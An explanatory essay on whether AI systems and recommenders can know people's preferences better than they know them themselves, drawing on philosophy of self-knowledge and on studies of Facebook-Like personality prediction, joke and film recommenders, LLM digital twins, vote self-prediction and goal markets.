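# Whether AI systems can know users' preferences better than users themselves

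## What would count as knowing someone's preferences better than they do?

Many computer systems now predict what a particular person wants. A recommender system, such as the software that picks the next film on a streaming service, ranks items for each user by predicting clicks, ratings or viewing time. Assistants built on large language models draw on a wider range of material. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes the company's Gemini model searching a user's past restaurant reservations "to understand what you love". Executives and journalists have claimed for years that such systems will know people better than people know themselves. Whether they could depends on what a preference is and what would show that a claim about one is right.

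Suppose a traveller who has booked window seats on nine out of ten flights now tells his AI assistant to book him an aisle seat. Anyone guessing from his booking history alone would guess window. He may have misspoken, be acting on a whim he will regret during the flight, or have a sore knee he has not mentioned. Even in this low-stakes case, it is unclear what it would mean for the assistant to be right about his preference and for him to be wrong.

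### Four senses of "preference"

In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) separated four everyday uses of the word "preference". People may mean that they enjoy one thing more than another, that they judge it better, that they favour it (as when an employer gives some applicants a better chance), or that they choose it. Favouring doesn't apply to aeroplane seats, but the other three uses do. A judgement may be hasty or well informed, and the well-informed kind, a considered preference, matters most here. A question about self-knowledge must also cover the felt want, the pull towards something that a person notices before judging or doing anything. The traveller's "preference" could therefore be a disposition to choose, expected enjoyment, a felt want or a considered preference.

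If a preference is a disposition to choose, "he prefers the window" means that he would pick the window if both seats were available. Later bookings show whether that is true, and anyone who can see them can check. The traveller may well remember his own bookings less accurately than the airline's database records them. The claim also needs to specify the conditions of the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a guest who stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but leaves in a hurry when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, though his taste for tea has not changed. Similarly, a window seat on a two-hour flight and one on a fourteen-hour flight may be different options.

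A claim about which seat the traveller will enjoy more needs a different test, because it is a forecast of how the flight will feel. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a decision, from experienced utility, how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome feels. People can report an experience as it happens or from memory, but the paper points to systematic errors in memory, which can even lead people to prefer an option that is worse in some respect and better in none. The traveller is therefore the person to ask, but his report during the flight is better evidence than his memory of it, and what he says before take-off is only a prediction. An assistant could make a better prediction without contradicting anything he later feels. A fair comparison takes several flights, because he sits in only one of the two seats each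 time.

The main evidence for a felt want is the traveller's own report of it, though other people can also watch what he does. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), points out that a brain scan can identify pain only because researchers have already matched scans to what people reported feeling. Software that infers wants from clicks seems to depend on self-reports in the same way.

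Self-report can still be wrong. The encyclopedia's example is Kate, who trusts her mother but believes she distrusts her because her therapist says so. An AI system could mislead a user in the same way. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* (2026), the clinician Grant Blashki describes ChatGPT presenting him with a portrait of his year, which he accepted "without question". He also thought it was accurate, and it may have been. But a person's self-report is weaker evidence that a description is accurate once they have read it.

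A considered preference is what someone would endorse on reflection, with the relevant facts in view. The philosopher Richard Arneson's version requires thorough deliberation, full pertinent information, a calm mood and no errors of reasoning. Nobody quite meets those conditions, so nobody can directly check a claim about what someone would prefer under them. The closest test is to tell the traveller what he may not know, such as that the free aisle seat is next to the toilets, then give him time and ask again. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) that choosing these conditions is itself a preference about which of one's preferences should count, and that some people feel their emotional moments show what they really want better than their calm ones do. If so, a general theory of good reasoning is not enough for an assistant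 to work out the traveller's considered preference, because it would also need to know what he accepts as good reasoning.

One man can give a different answer in each sense. He clicks on the window out of habit, would have a more comfortable flight on the aisle, feels a tug towards the view, and after thinking about his knee endorses the aisle. "The assistant knows that he prefers the window" could then be true of his habits and false of what he would endorse. (All this supposes that he has a settled preference to know, when people form some preferences only as they answer the question.)

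### What people say and what they choose

Economists and computer scientists often sort preferences by the evidence for them. A person expresses a stated preference when asked or in an instruction. An observer infers a revealed preference from what the person chooses or does. The traveller has stated a preference for the aisle, but his history seems to reveal a preference for the window.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists have not gone that far. Hausman takes preferences to be judgements about which option is better all things considered, and *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman 2024) defends his view that revealed preference theory is "completely untenable". The chief difficulty is that choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. If the traveller booked window seats because he thought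 they were quieter, learning that they are not could change his bookings without changing his wish for quiet. Johanna Thoma, one of Hausman's critics, replies that economists often have good reasons to leave the causes of choice out of their models. This is a fair defence of a method for describing behaviour, but it is less help to an assistant that must decide whether an old pattern applies to a new flight.

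Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observing a person's behaviour cannot reveal both their preferences and how rational they are without an added assumption about what rational behaviour would look like. The window bookings are equally consistent with a man who likes windows and books with care and a man who likes aisles but accepts whatever seat the airline's website has preselected.

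What people say about their preferences can also be unreliable. They may answer dishonestly, be swayed by the phrasing of a question, or struggle to put what they want into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tried to measure this last problem. They analysed 267 people who made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent, running on the language model Claude Opus 4.5, received a person's choices, and another received the written instructions. The researchers compared both agents' predictions with 13 new choices by the same person. The agent with the past choices got 74% right and the agent with the instructions got 71%, while an agent with no information about the person got 65%. When Claude wrote the instructions from the 13 choices, accuracy was 73%. So written instructions could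 convey nearly as much about a person's preferences as the choices did, but people had trouble writing them.

The gap is small, and because it was measured against later choices, the result concerns what participants were disposed to choose. Nobody asked them which lottery they would endorse on reflection. They were also writing a general policy for choices they had not yet seen, which is much harder than asking for an aisle seat. Ellis and Huang give an example closer to the traveller's: someone asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover, which the instruction never ruled out. The agent could sensibly use past bookings to fill in what the instruction left out. Using them to book a window seat for a man who has asked for an aisle would contradict his instruction, and evidence that people's instructions are incomplete does little to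 support doing that.

Whether people's stated preferences match their ratings can depend on how researchers measure the attributes. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven attributes of an AI system's responses mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Someone who said that creativity mattered a lot, for example, tended to give higher ratings to models that the other participants considered creative. When the researchers instead calculated each attribute from the wording of the responses, people's priorities no longer matched their ratings. A researcher with only the computed measures might have concluded that these people did not know what they liked, though the mismatch could come partly from the measures.

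The traveller's instruction, "Book me an aisle seat," is both a statement and a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can treat an answer to "which do you prefer?" either as a report on the speaker's mind or as one more piece of behaviour. Because the traveller has an assistant, giving the instruction is how he chooses a seat. Someone who trusted only choices would therefore have to count it as his most recent choice and the only one about this flight.

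### Why a person's word has special standing

People ordinarily defer to one another about their own minds. Philosophers call this first-person authority, and they defend it on two rather different grounds.

One is access. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers hold that people can know their own mental states in a way nobody else can, and that this knowledge is more secure than other empirical knowledge. Few now think it infallible, and some think it involves a good deal of inference. Krista Lawlor gives the example of Katherine, who finds herself thinking "have another" beside her son's crib and has to work out whether this is a longing or an idle thought. She imagines a newborn in her arms, notices that she feels happy, and concludes that she wants another child. If Lawlor is right, the traveller is also interpreting evidence about himself. He has his thoughts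 and feelings as evidence, which the assistant lacks, but the assistant may have records that he has forgotten. His access is also mostly to his present states, so it gives him no special knowledge of how his back will feel in the sixth hour of a flight.

The other ground is that people can settle what they want by deciding. When people are asked whether there will be a war, they find out what they believe by thinking about the state of the world, not by inspecting themselves for a belief. Richard Moran builds on this observation to argue that people have authority over their attitudes because they make up their minds on the basis of reasons. The traveller can likewise decide which seat he wants by thinking about legroom and the view. Victoria McGeer adds that saying "I want to go to the beach" commits the speaker to acting accordingly. People can predict their own behaviour very well because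 they can make the predictions come true. On this account, the nine window bookings do not outweigh the traveller's answer of "aisle", because the answer is a commitment he makes true by sitting there rather than a guess about himself.

Critics answer that controlling an attitude is different from knowing it, and that Moran's and McGeer's approach must explain how the control yields the knowledge. Several also doubt that the method of looking at the world works for desires as it does for beliefs. The traveller can decide to take the aisle seat, but he cannot decide to stop craving the view. People also sometimes fail to do what they have decided to do. The traveller's decision therefore gives his word great weight about what he intends, somewhat less about what he will do, and hardly any about what he will enjoy.

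Liran Razinsky (2023) argues in *Better than they know themselves?* that algorithmic knowledge and self-understanding differ in kind, so neither can be "better", because people play a part in making themselves what they are. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said that he realised at 21 that he was gay, and that an algorithm tracking his eye movements might have known it when he was 14. Razinsky replies that coming to understand oneself as gay is part of what being gay is for that person, so the algorithm would have known something earlier without knowing what Harari later knew. This argument seems right about what an experience means to the person who has it, but it is less convincing for narrower questions. If a man and a model both predict which seat he will book next month, both forecasts can be checked against the seat he books.

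### Three claims that people run together

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that Google would know its users better than their intimate partners do, adding, "Better, perhaps, than even yourself." Razinsky objects that this treats self-knowledge as the next level to surpass, and describes a further step that often follows, in which people should trust and adopt an algorithm's results because those results are better than what they could work out themselves. That makes three claims: the machine knows a person better than those close to him do, it knows him better than he knows himself, and it may therefore act on its inferences about him even when they contradict what he has said.

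A model can predict someone's preferences better than their friends do and still do worse than the person. The traveller's wife might guess his seat correctly six times in ten, a model seven times, and he himself nine, since he has access to his own thoughts and makes the decision. The best-known comparison with friends, which used Facebook Likes, scored the computer and the friends against the person's own questionnaire answers. No prediction can be more accurate than self-report when self-report is the standard of correctness. To show that a model predicts better than the person, researchers need a forecast from each and an outcome that neither forecast defines, such as a later choice or enjoyment reported during the experience.

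If a model predicts a traveller's bookings better than he does, it knows his preferences better only in the sense that was measured, and he may mean something else when he says what he prefers. The model may be predicting a habit he has just decided to drop. It is also more accurate only on average, so it can be wrong in a particular case. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* warns that Gemini might see hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and infer that they love golf, when they are there because they love their son. Google's remedy is for the user to tell Gemini that it is wrong, which works only if Gemini gives the correction more weight than the photos.

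People are not always good at judging when to rely on a prediction, which gives some support to the case for overruling them. Ellis and Huang asked participants whether an agent with their past choices or one with their instructions should choose for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not reliably better than chance. But the participants still made that decision, and making it poorly does not by itself entitle someone else to make it for them. A waiter may be able to predict a regular customer's order better than she can, but when she orders the fish, he brings it, even if he is sure she will wish she had ordered the steak. To justify bringing the steak, he would need both an accurate guess and a principle for when one person may act on a better guess against another's word.

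## Do computers judge people better than their friends and family do?

The claim that software knows people better than their friends do became famous through one study of Facebook users. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a statistical model's judgments of people's personalities with those made by their friends and relatives. The judgments covered five broad traits that psychologists call the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the tendency to worry and get upset). Traits are not the same as preferences, since a very open person is more likely than most to enjoy an odd film but may not want to watch one tonight. Still, a model that could infer someone's traits from their clicks would capture part of what they are like.

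### Likes against friends

The 86,220 volunteers used a Facebook app called myPersonality to describe themselves in a 100-item questionnaire. They also gave the researchers access to their Likes, the clicks with which users mark bands, films, brands and ideas they approve of. The researchers used regression to predict each trait from the Likes. In effect, this gives each Like a positive or negative weight, depending on how the volunteers who clicked it tended to score, and adds up the weights of everything a person has Liked. Likes for "Salvador Dali" and "meditation", for example, went with high openness, according to the University of Cambridge, where two of the authors worked. The researchers tested the weights on volunteers whose answers they had not used to calculate them.

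Volunteers could also invite friends and relatives to judge them on a 10-item version of the questionnaire. The researchers obtained one such judgement for 17,622 volunteers and two for 14,410. They used correlation to measure how closely each judge's scores followed the volunteers' own. A correlation is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they line up perfectly. It was 0.56 for the computer and 0.49 for the friends and relatives.

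The difference is real but modest. Suppose we pick two volunteers at random and ask which is more extraverted. If the scores follow a bell curve, a judge with a correlation of 0.56 would be right about 69% of the time and a judge with 0.49 about 66%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The computer's accuracy depended on how many Likes it had. It needed 10 to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse. The average Facebook user had about 227, so for a typical user the computer was more accurate than a parent or sibling but less accurate than a spouse.

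The researchers found that the friends were about as accurate as people in decades of earlier work on how well people judge those they know, so they do not seem to have been unusually poor judges. Connelly and Ones (2010) had combined much of that work, covering 44,178 people in 263 samples. But the friends answered only 10 questions, as the news site Quartz pointed out, while the volunteers answered 100. Shorter questionnaires measure a trait less precisely, which tends to lower a correlation, so the difference in length may explain some of the gap between 0.49 and 0.56.

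Kosinski says the computer does better because it can store and analyse far more information than a person can, while people give too much weight to one or two examples. This is plausible, since a friend may remember one wild party for years. The researchers conceded that people may still be better at judging traits that leave no digital footprint or take subtle thinking to detect.

### The volunteer's answers as the answer key

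When every judge is scored against the volunteer's own answers, the computer cannot outscore the volunteer. This scoring may also be unfair to his friends and family. If a man rates himself as very reliable and his brother, who has lent him money, rates him as unreliable, the brother loses marks even if he is right.

The computer doesn't have this problem, because the researchers fitted it to thousands of self-descriptions. If people who Like motivational speakers tend to overrate their own reliability, the model will learn to predict those inflated ratings, and its accuracy will go up. The friends had no such training and were presumably trying to describe what the man was actually like. So the study is good evidence that a model with enough Likes can predict how someone will describe himself better than most of his friends can, but weaker evidence that his friends know him less well.

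Youyou and colleagues also found that computer models agreed with each other more than human judges did. This adds little evidence that the models judge people better, since two models built in the same way can share the same mistakes. Two friends may also disagree while both describing the volunteer correctly, because one knows him from work and the other from football.

Only outcomes from outside the personality questionnaire could show whether the computer did better than the volunteers themselves. For each volunteer, the researchers had up to three sets of trait scores, from the volunteer, a friend and the computer. They tested how well each set predicted 13 life outcomes and other characteristics, including physical health, political attitudes and substance use. The computer's scores predicted all of these except life satisfaction better than the friends' scores did. They predicted four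 better than the volunteers' own scores did: Facebook activity, substance use, field of study and the size of the person's social network.

This is the study's best evidence that a computer can judge people better than they judge themselves, but there are two reasons to be careful with it. One is that Likes contain information that has little to do with personality. Someone who has Liked several brands of vodka probably drinks, and someone who has Liked a page about bridge design may well study engineering. The regression turns Likes into a score for extraversion or openness, but the score can include some of this other information. Facebook activity is even easier to predict, because Likes are themselves Facebook activity.

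The other reason is that a personality questionnaire is a poor measure of a person's view of his own drinking, because people don't work out how much they drink from their personality scores. The researchers compared trait scores from Likes with trait scores from the questionnaire, but they didn't compare the computer's guess about whether a volunteer drank with the volunteer's own answer. Most of the outcomes were self-reported, so for those the person's own answer was again treated as the correct one.

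### Jokes and unusual tastes

In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) ran a test closer to preferences, asking whether a recommender system could predict which jokes a person would find funny. They chose humor because human judges have many advantages in it. A friend, for example, understands the joke and knows the person. *It's No Joke*, a short account of the research, describes an experiment with 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. The recommender predicted people's reactions better than strangers, friends or family did.

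The recommender used data on how other people had reacted to jokes. The usual method for such systems is collaborative filtering, which *Recommendation as Generalization* (Bourgin, Abbott and Griffiths, 2020) describes as using data from many users to predict what a new user will like. One version finds people whose past ratings resemble the new user's and predicts her opinion of an item from theirs. Another finds items similar to the ones she liked. Neither needs information about what makes an item good, such as why a joke is funny.

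Some of the recommender's lead may therefore come from having better information about the jokes, rather than about the person. A husband may be an excellent judge of his wife's humour and still not know that almost nobody finds a certain joke funny. A system with thousands of ratings has that information, so it can predict that she won't laugh either, and it will be right if she is like most people.

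This method works less well for people with unusual tastes. Bourgin and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Krishnan and colleagues in which even strangers could outperform a recommender for users with atypical profiles. For example, few users share the tastes of a woman who listens almost entirely to death metal and Gregorian chant, so software that relies on similar users may offer her more metal and more choral music. A stranger who looks at her whole list might notice that she likes slow, austere music with low voices and suggest something that no similar user has ever played. Recommenders have changed a great deal since 2008, so this result is not a fair guide to how they perform now. But any method that learns from similar people still has less to learn from when there are few of them.

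Even though the joke recommender was more accurate, people were reluctant to rely on it. Yeomans and colleagues found that this was partly because people believed a human's way of recommending was easier to understand, and they concluded that recommenders need to be understood as well as accurate. People who avoid the recommender miss some jokes they would have liked, but it is reasonable to want to know where a recommendation came from. An explanation gives the listener a chance to correct a mistaken assumption, which a bare prediction doesn't. If a friend says "you'll like this one, you loved the one about the dentist", the listener can answer that she only laughed at the dentist joke to be polite.

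The joke experiment, like the Facebook study, measured accuracy against the person's own responses, and it compared the recommender's predictions with other people's, not with the person's own predictions of how she would rate the jokes.

### When a good score comes from guessing the average

Language models let researchers repeat something like the Facebook study using people's writing instead of their Likes. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) made digital twins of 125 people from the myPersonality data. A digital twin is a language model given one person's data and asked to answer as that person would. Here the data were the person's Facebook posts, typically about 870 words. The researchers used GPT-4 and three much smaller models, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Each model filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as the person who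 wrote the posts, and the researchers compared the resulting trait scores with the person's real ones on a scale from 1 to 5.

When GPT-4 was given the questions one at a time, its openness scores were off by 0.50 points on average. Scores picked at random from the range found in the general population were off by 0.68 points. Gemma and Llama were off by only 0.47 points with no posts at all, so GPT-4's advantage over random scores may not have come from information in the posts.

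A model can do this because most people are close to average on most traits. For example, suppose ten people have a mean score of 3.5. One model has no information about any of them and guesses 3.5 every time. Another can tell them apart but misses each person's true score by 0.6 points.

| True score | Number of people | Error when guessing 3.5 for everyone | Error of the model that tells people apart |
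|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 3.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 4.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5.0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Average error | | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The uninformed model has the lower average error. Its predictions are exactly right for the four people in the middle but badly wrong for the two at the ends, because it gives the same prediction for both.

Di Cursi and colleagues checked for this pattern by calculating the error separately for people with low, middling and high scores. GPT-4's error on openness was 0.50 overall, but about 1.1 for the quarter of people with the lowest scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the top quarter. The median score in the sample was 4.25 out of 5, so a model that describes everyone as fairly open will be close for most people and far off for the rest. The posts helped GPT-4 somewhat, since its error without them was 0.58, but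 its predictions for the least open people were worse than the random draw.

The random draw is also an easy baseline to beat. When scores follow a bell curve, drawing at random produces errors about 1.4 times as large as guessing the mean every time, because the draw adds its own scatter to the scatter in people's real scores. Always guessing the mean would therefore have given an error of roughly 0.5 points on openness, about the same as GPT-4's. Large improvements can also mislead. On agreeableness, with all the questions asked at once, giving Llama the posts cut its error from 1.33 to 0.68, but most of that improvement came from correcting a very poor default answer, since the random draw's error was 0.75.

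None of this undoes the Facebook result, because Youyou and colleagues reported correlations, and a model that gives everyone the same score has no correlation with anything. Their 0.56 therefore shows that Likes carried information about individuals. (It can't be compared with GPT-4's 0.50, which is an average error, where lower is better.) But a regression that minimizes squared error and reaches a correlation of 0.56 still pulls its predictions towards the average. For example, someone two standard deviations above the mean for outgoingness, higher than about 98% of people, will typically get a predicted score only about 0.6 standard deviations above it, higher than about 73% of people.

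Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models the person's real trait scores and asked them to fill in the questionnaire to match. This should have been much easier, since the models no longer had to infer the person's traits. GPT-4 did well for extraversion and neuroticism, including for people with very high or low scores, but was less consistent for the other three traits. The smaller models often drifted towards typical answers when a person's scores were very high or low. So part of the trouble is acting out an unusual personality, even when the model has an exact description of it.

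More writing did not reliably help either. When the researchers gave GPT-4 increasingly large portions of the six longest sets of posts, its errors sometimes fell, sometimes rose and sometimes stayed flat. The limits of the models may explain this as much as the limits of the posts. GPT-4 dates from 2023, the other three models were small even by the standards of their time, and the researchers acknowledge that newer commercial models may do better, especially with long texts. Facebook posts also provide limited information about what someone is like. Other researchers have given models much more information about each person and tested them on survey answers and choices as well as traits.

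## Can a machine forecast your choices and enjoyment better than you can?

A self-forecast is a person's prediction of their own later choice, behaviour or enjoyment. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared a working recommender's predictions with its own users' self-forecasts for films they had not yet seen. They believe this is the first such comparison. The Facebook study and the joke experiment did not compare the machine with self-forecasts.

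### Guessing how much you will like a film

A research lab at the University of Minnesota runs MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films. Members rate films they have seen, from half a star to five stars, and the site predicts how they would rate others. From March 2023 to May 2024, the lab also showed members a film title on the homepage and asked whether they had seen the film. Those who had not could say how they expected to rate it.

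Members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts, but 3,200 members left 26,020 guesses. Chen and colleagues found 551 cases, from 277 members, in which the member rated the film at least a day after guessing. The median gap was 58 days. The researchers excluded ratings from the first day because most came within half an hour of the guess, too soon to have watched the film. Those members had probably realised that they had already seen it.

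The guesses competed with four machine forecasts. One was MovieLens's own predicted rating. The researchers built the other three from up to 33 million ratings, including everything the member had rated before making the guess:

- Matrix factorization describes each film and each member with 64 numbers, roughly the film's qualities and the member's taste for them, and predicts a high rating when the two sets match.
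- The item-neighbourhood model starts from the member's ratings of the 20 films most similar to the new one.
- The "stacked machine" combines all the other forecasts with facts such as the film's age and genres. It learned how much weight to give each from other members' ratings in the same study.

| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error (stars) | Pairs of films in the right order |
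|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Stacked machine | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Item neighbourhood | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Film's average rating from all members | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |

The member's guess was the most accurate forecast of the rating. For comparison, when members rated the same film twice, typically three years apart, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.86, so even a member's earlier rating of a film doesn't perfectly predict their later one.

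Members might have beaten the machines just by knowing which films have a good reputation and how generously they themselves give stars. To check this, the researchers removed the part of each rating that the film's average and the member's average could explain. Members' guesses had a correlation of 0.63 with what was left, compared with 0.47 for the best machine. So members were also better than the machines at predicting how well a particular film would suit them.

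Adding the member's guess to all the information available to the machines cut the squared error by 26%, but adding that information to the guess brought no clear improvement. Summaries of a member's earlier guesses about other films did not detectably improve the predictions, so the site could not have asked a few questions once and reused the answers, at least in the ways the researchers tried.

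One worry is that the guess influenced the rating. Someone who has said "four stars" may later give four stars to be consistent. The researchers had a neat check on this, because 238 guesses concerned films that the member had in fact rated before, typically about four years earlier, and now claimed not to have seen. A guess can't change a rating that already exists, and these guesses still had a correlation of 0.67 with the old ratings. (The check isn't perfect, since a person who has forgotten watching a film may keep a vague sense that it was dull.)

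People may also copy a machine's forecast or react against it. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) found in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* that people dividing money with someone else gave less after seeing an AI's prediction of their choice, though they were not significantly more likely to give an amount outside the predicted range. MovieLens shows its predictions around the site, but members' guesses matched them only slightly more often than chance.

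The 551 ratings are also an unusual sample. Members later rated about 10% of the films they expected to give five stars and under 1% of those they expected to give one star, so the comparison mostly covers films that people wanted to see. The members' lead grew when the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of guess that rarely led to a rating, but this weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as a member disliking a film so much that she never went back to rate it. MovieLens members are also enthusiasts who keep records of what they watch. The three trained recommenders use standard methods, so newer systems built on large neural networks or language models might do better.

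### Ratings and rankings

The results in the table's last column are much closer than those in the other two. Members clearly beat MovieLens's own recommender at ordering their films, but their lead over the three trained recommenders was only five to eight percentage points and could have been due to chance.

A forecaster can predict ratings well but rank the options poorly, or the reverse. Suppose a woman will end up giving three films 4.5, 4 and 2 stars. She guesses 4, 4.5 and 2, which is off by a third of a star on average but reverses the top two. A machine predicts 3.5, 3.4 and 3.3, which is off by almost a full star on average but gets the order exactly right. The machine's forecast is more useful if she has already decided to watch one of the three tonight, but her own is more useful for deciding whether any of them is worth paying a babysitter for.

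Most recommenders are built to rank items, so this result matters more to a streaming service than the prediction errors measured in stars. But it rests on only 77 members, because the others had not given different ratings to any two films, and a sample that small could miss a real lead of several points for either side. The members' advantage in ordering also seemed to fade with time. Among ratings made at least 90 days after the guess, members put 56% of pairs in the right order, compared with 66% for matrix factorization and 73% for the item-neighbourhood model, though only 27 members had enough ratings for that comparison.

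### When a stranger's report works better

The members' success is surprising, because psychologists have found that people are poor at predicting their own feelings. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe an "impact bias", in which people tend to overestimate how strongly they will react to a future event and for how long. They report that this happens even when people know what the event is likely to involve.

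Gilbert et al. (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested whether people predict their enjoyment of an event better from the report of someone who has experienced it than from information about the event itself. In one experiment, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. After making her forecast, each woman received the information she had not seen, so all of them knew the same things before the date. Relying on the other woman's report halved the error, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. Yet 84% of the women thought the profile and photograph would be the better guide to a future date.

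In the other experiment, 88 students forecast how they would feel if someone who had read their writing gave them an unflattering personality type. Half read full descriptions of the possible types, and the other half learned only how one earlier student had felt on receiving the unflattering one. The second group's forecasting error was 63% smaller. In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert's explanation is that people overestimate how different they are from one another.

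A recommender that uses other people's ratings relies on the same idea, so this is the best psychological argument for expecting machines to predict better than users. But the film's average rating in the table also combines strangers' reports, and it was far less accurate than the member's own guess.

People in the two studies had very different information. A woman looking at a stranger's photograph has little idea how he will behave over five minutes, so another woman's report helps. A MovieLens member often knows the director or the genre and has watched hundreds of films. People may also react more similarly to an insulting personality profile than to horror films, and another person's reaction is a better guide when people react similarly.

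The speed-dating experiment was also small. It involved 33 women, and only 25 made forecasts, presumably because the first woman to meet each of the eight men supplied the report for the others. The women made the forecasts themselves in both conditions, so the experiment compares two kinds of information a person can use. It does not show that a machine would beat a person who had both.

### Forecasting what you will do

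Elections offer a larger test, because American states keep public records of who voted. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, matched 29,403 interviews conducted before three elections to those records. In the 2008 presidential election, 13% of the people who said they were almost certain to vote did not vote. More than half of those who said they would not vote did, although only 201 people gave that answer. In a 2009 election in New Jersey, 54% of the people who said they would vote did not.

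The New Jersey survey was an especially hard test of self-knowledge. It covered Black and Hispanic voters who had turned out for the 2008 presidential election but not in 2006, so it was unclear whether they would vote in a lesser election. The callers had also just told them that the call was meant to encourage them to vote, which made it awkward to say they wouldn't.

The researchers then compared how well people's predictions and their voting history explained turnout. The table shows the share of the variation in turnout that each explained in models that also included age and gender.

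| Election | Self-prediction | Past voting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential | 4.0% | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| 2009 New Jersey | 3.5% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| 2011 Wisconsin recall | 13.6% | 18.1% | 22.1% |

In all three elections, people's past voting records, which can be checked without artificial intelligence, were a better guide to whether they would vote than what they said they would do. Their answers still added some information. In 2008, among people who had voted in neither of the previous two general elections, roughly two in three of those who said they were almost certain to vote did so, compared with about three in ten of those who said they would not.

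Forgetting how often they vote does not seem to explain why people mispredict whether they will vote. In Wisconsin, interviewers asked half the respondents about a recent election before asking for a prediction, and the other half afterwards. Most people remembered correctly whether they had voted, and each group's predictions were right about 80% of the time.

Some people who are polled about whether they will vote may know more than they say. *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote* reports that, among people who said they would vote, those the telephone caller rated as certain to vote were twice as likely to do so as those the caller rated as unlikely. The callers were picking up signs of uncertainty and deception. If a man says "yes, definitely" in a doubtful voice and then doesn't vote, his stated prediction was wrong, but his view of himself may have been fairly accurate.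 Rogers and Aida also note that some people may say "no" to end the call or to show disapproval of politics. Polls of this kind therefore probably understate how well people can predict their own voting.

People can fail to anticipate their own choices even when they have nobody to impress. University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* describes an experiment by Anujit Chakraborty and Chad Kendall in which participants chose how much of a dollar to leave in a risky investment, knowing they could withdraw it later if the investment did badly. When the time came, they almost always made the right choice. Yet about 60% of them let a bad outcome they would never have accepted affect how much they invested at the start, and 20 or more rounds of practice taught them very little. Anyone who had watched those rounds could have predicted the withdrawals. But the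 participants didn't have to state a prediction, so they may have known what they would do and failed to use that knowledge.

Outsiders don't always do better, for example when they predict whether people will meet personal goals. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), from the same team as the film study, analysed 6,150 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions such as "Will I go to the gym three times this week?" The price of a bet on "yes" is the crowd's estimate of its probability. Final prices averaged 49.4%, but the answer was "yes" only 45.0% of the time, a gap of 4.4 points. In markets about outside events, such as elections, the gap was 0.9 points.

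Prices ran too high even in markets where the person who set the goal never placed a bet, so the optimism did not come only from those people's bets. Laboratory studies have often found that people overrate their own chances and that observers are more realistic, but in these markets the goal-setters' own bets did much to correct the prices. Their bets supplied 38% of the movement towards the right answer, compared with 9% for people who had opened markets about outside events.

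This is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. Almost half of the person's contribution came in the final day, when, for example, someone who has been to the gym twice knows whether she is about to go again. The person also controls the result and usually reports it. For bets made more than a day before the market closed, the person's lead over strangers was too small to distinguish from chance.

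### The overall level and the individual case

Part of the disagreement between these studies may come from treating two kinds of error as one. An article in the magazine The Psychologist, citing experiments by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, reports that people overestimate the odds that they will buy a flower for charity, vote, or cooperate when money is at stake. Epley and Dunning's fuller conclusion was that self-knowledge helps people tell one case from another but biases the overall level of their predictions.

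In a hypothetical group of 100 students, 80 say they will give to a charity next week, but only 50 do. Those 50 include 48 of the students who said they would give and 2 of the 20 who said they would not. The students overestimate their giving as a group by 30 percentage points, but 66 of them predict their own behavior correctly. An observer who assigns each student a 50% chance of giving gets the overall rate exactly right but cannot tell which students will give. Tossing a coin for each student, the observer would be right about 50 times.

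Errors in the level are also much easier to correct. Anyone who knows that students overestimate by 30 points can adjust for it, but no adjustment will help the observer pick out the givers. Similarly, in the goal markets, Chen and colleagues corrected the later prices for the optimism they had found in earlier ones, but the forecasts improved by only about 1.5%, because the main weakness of the prices was that they did not separate successes from failures well.

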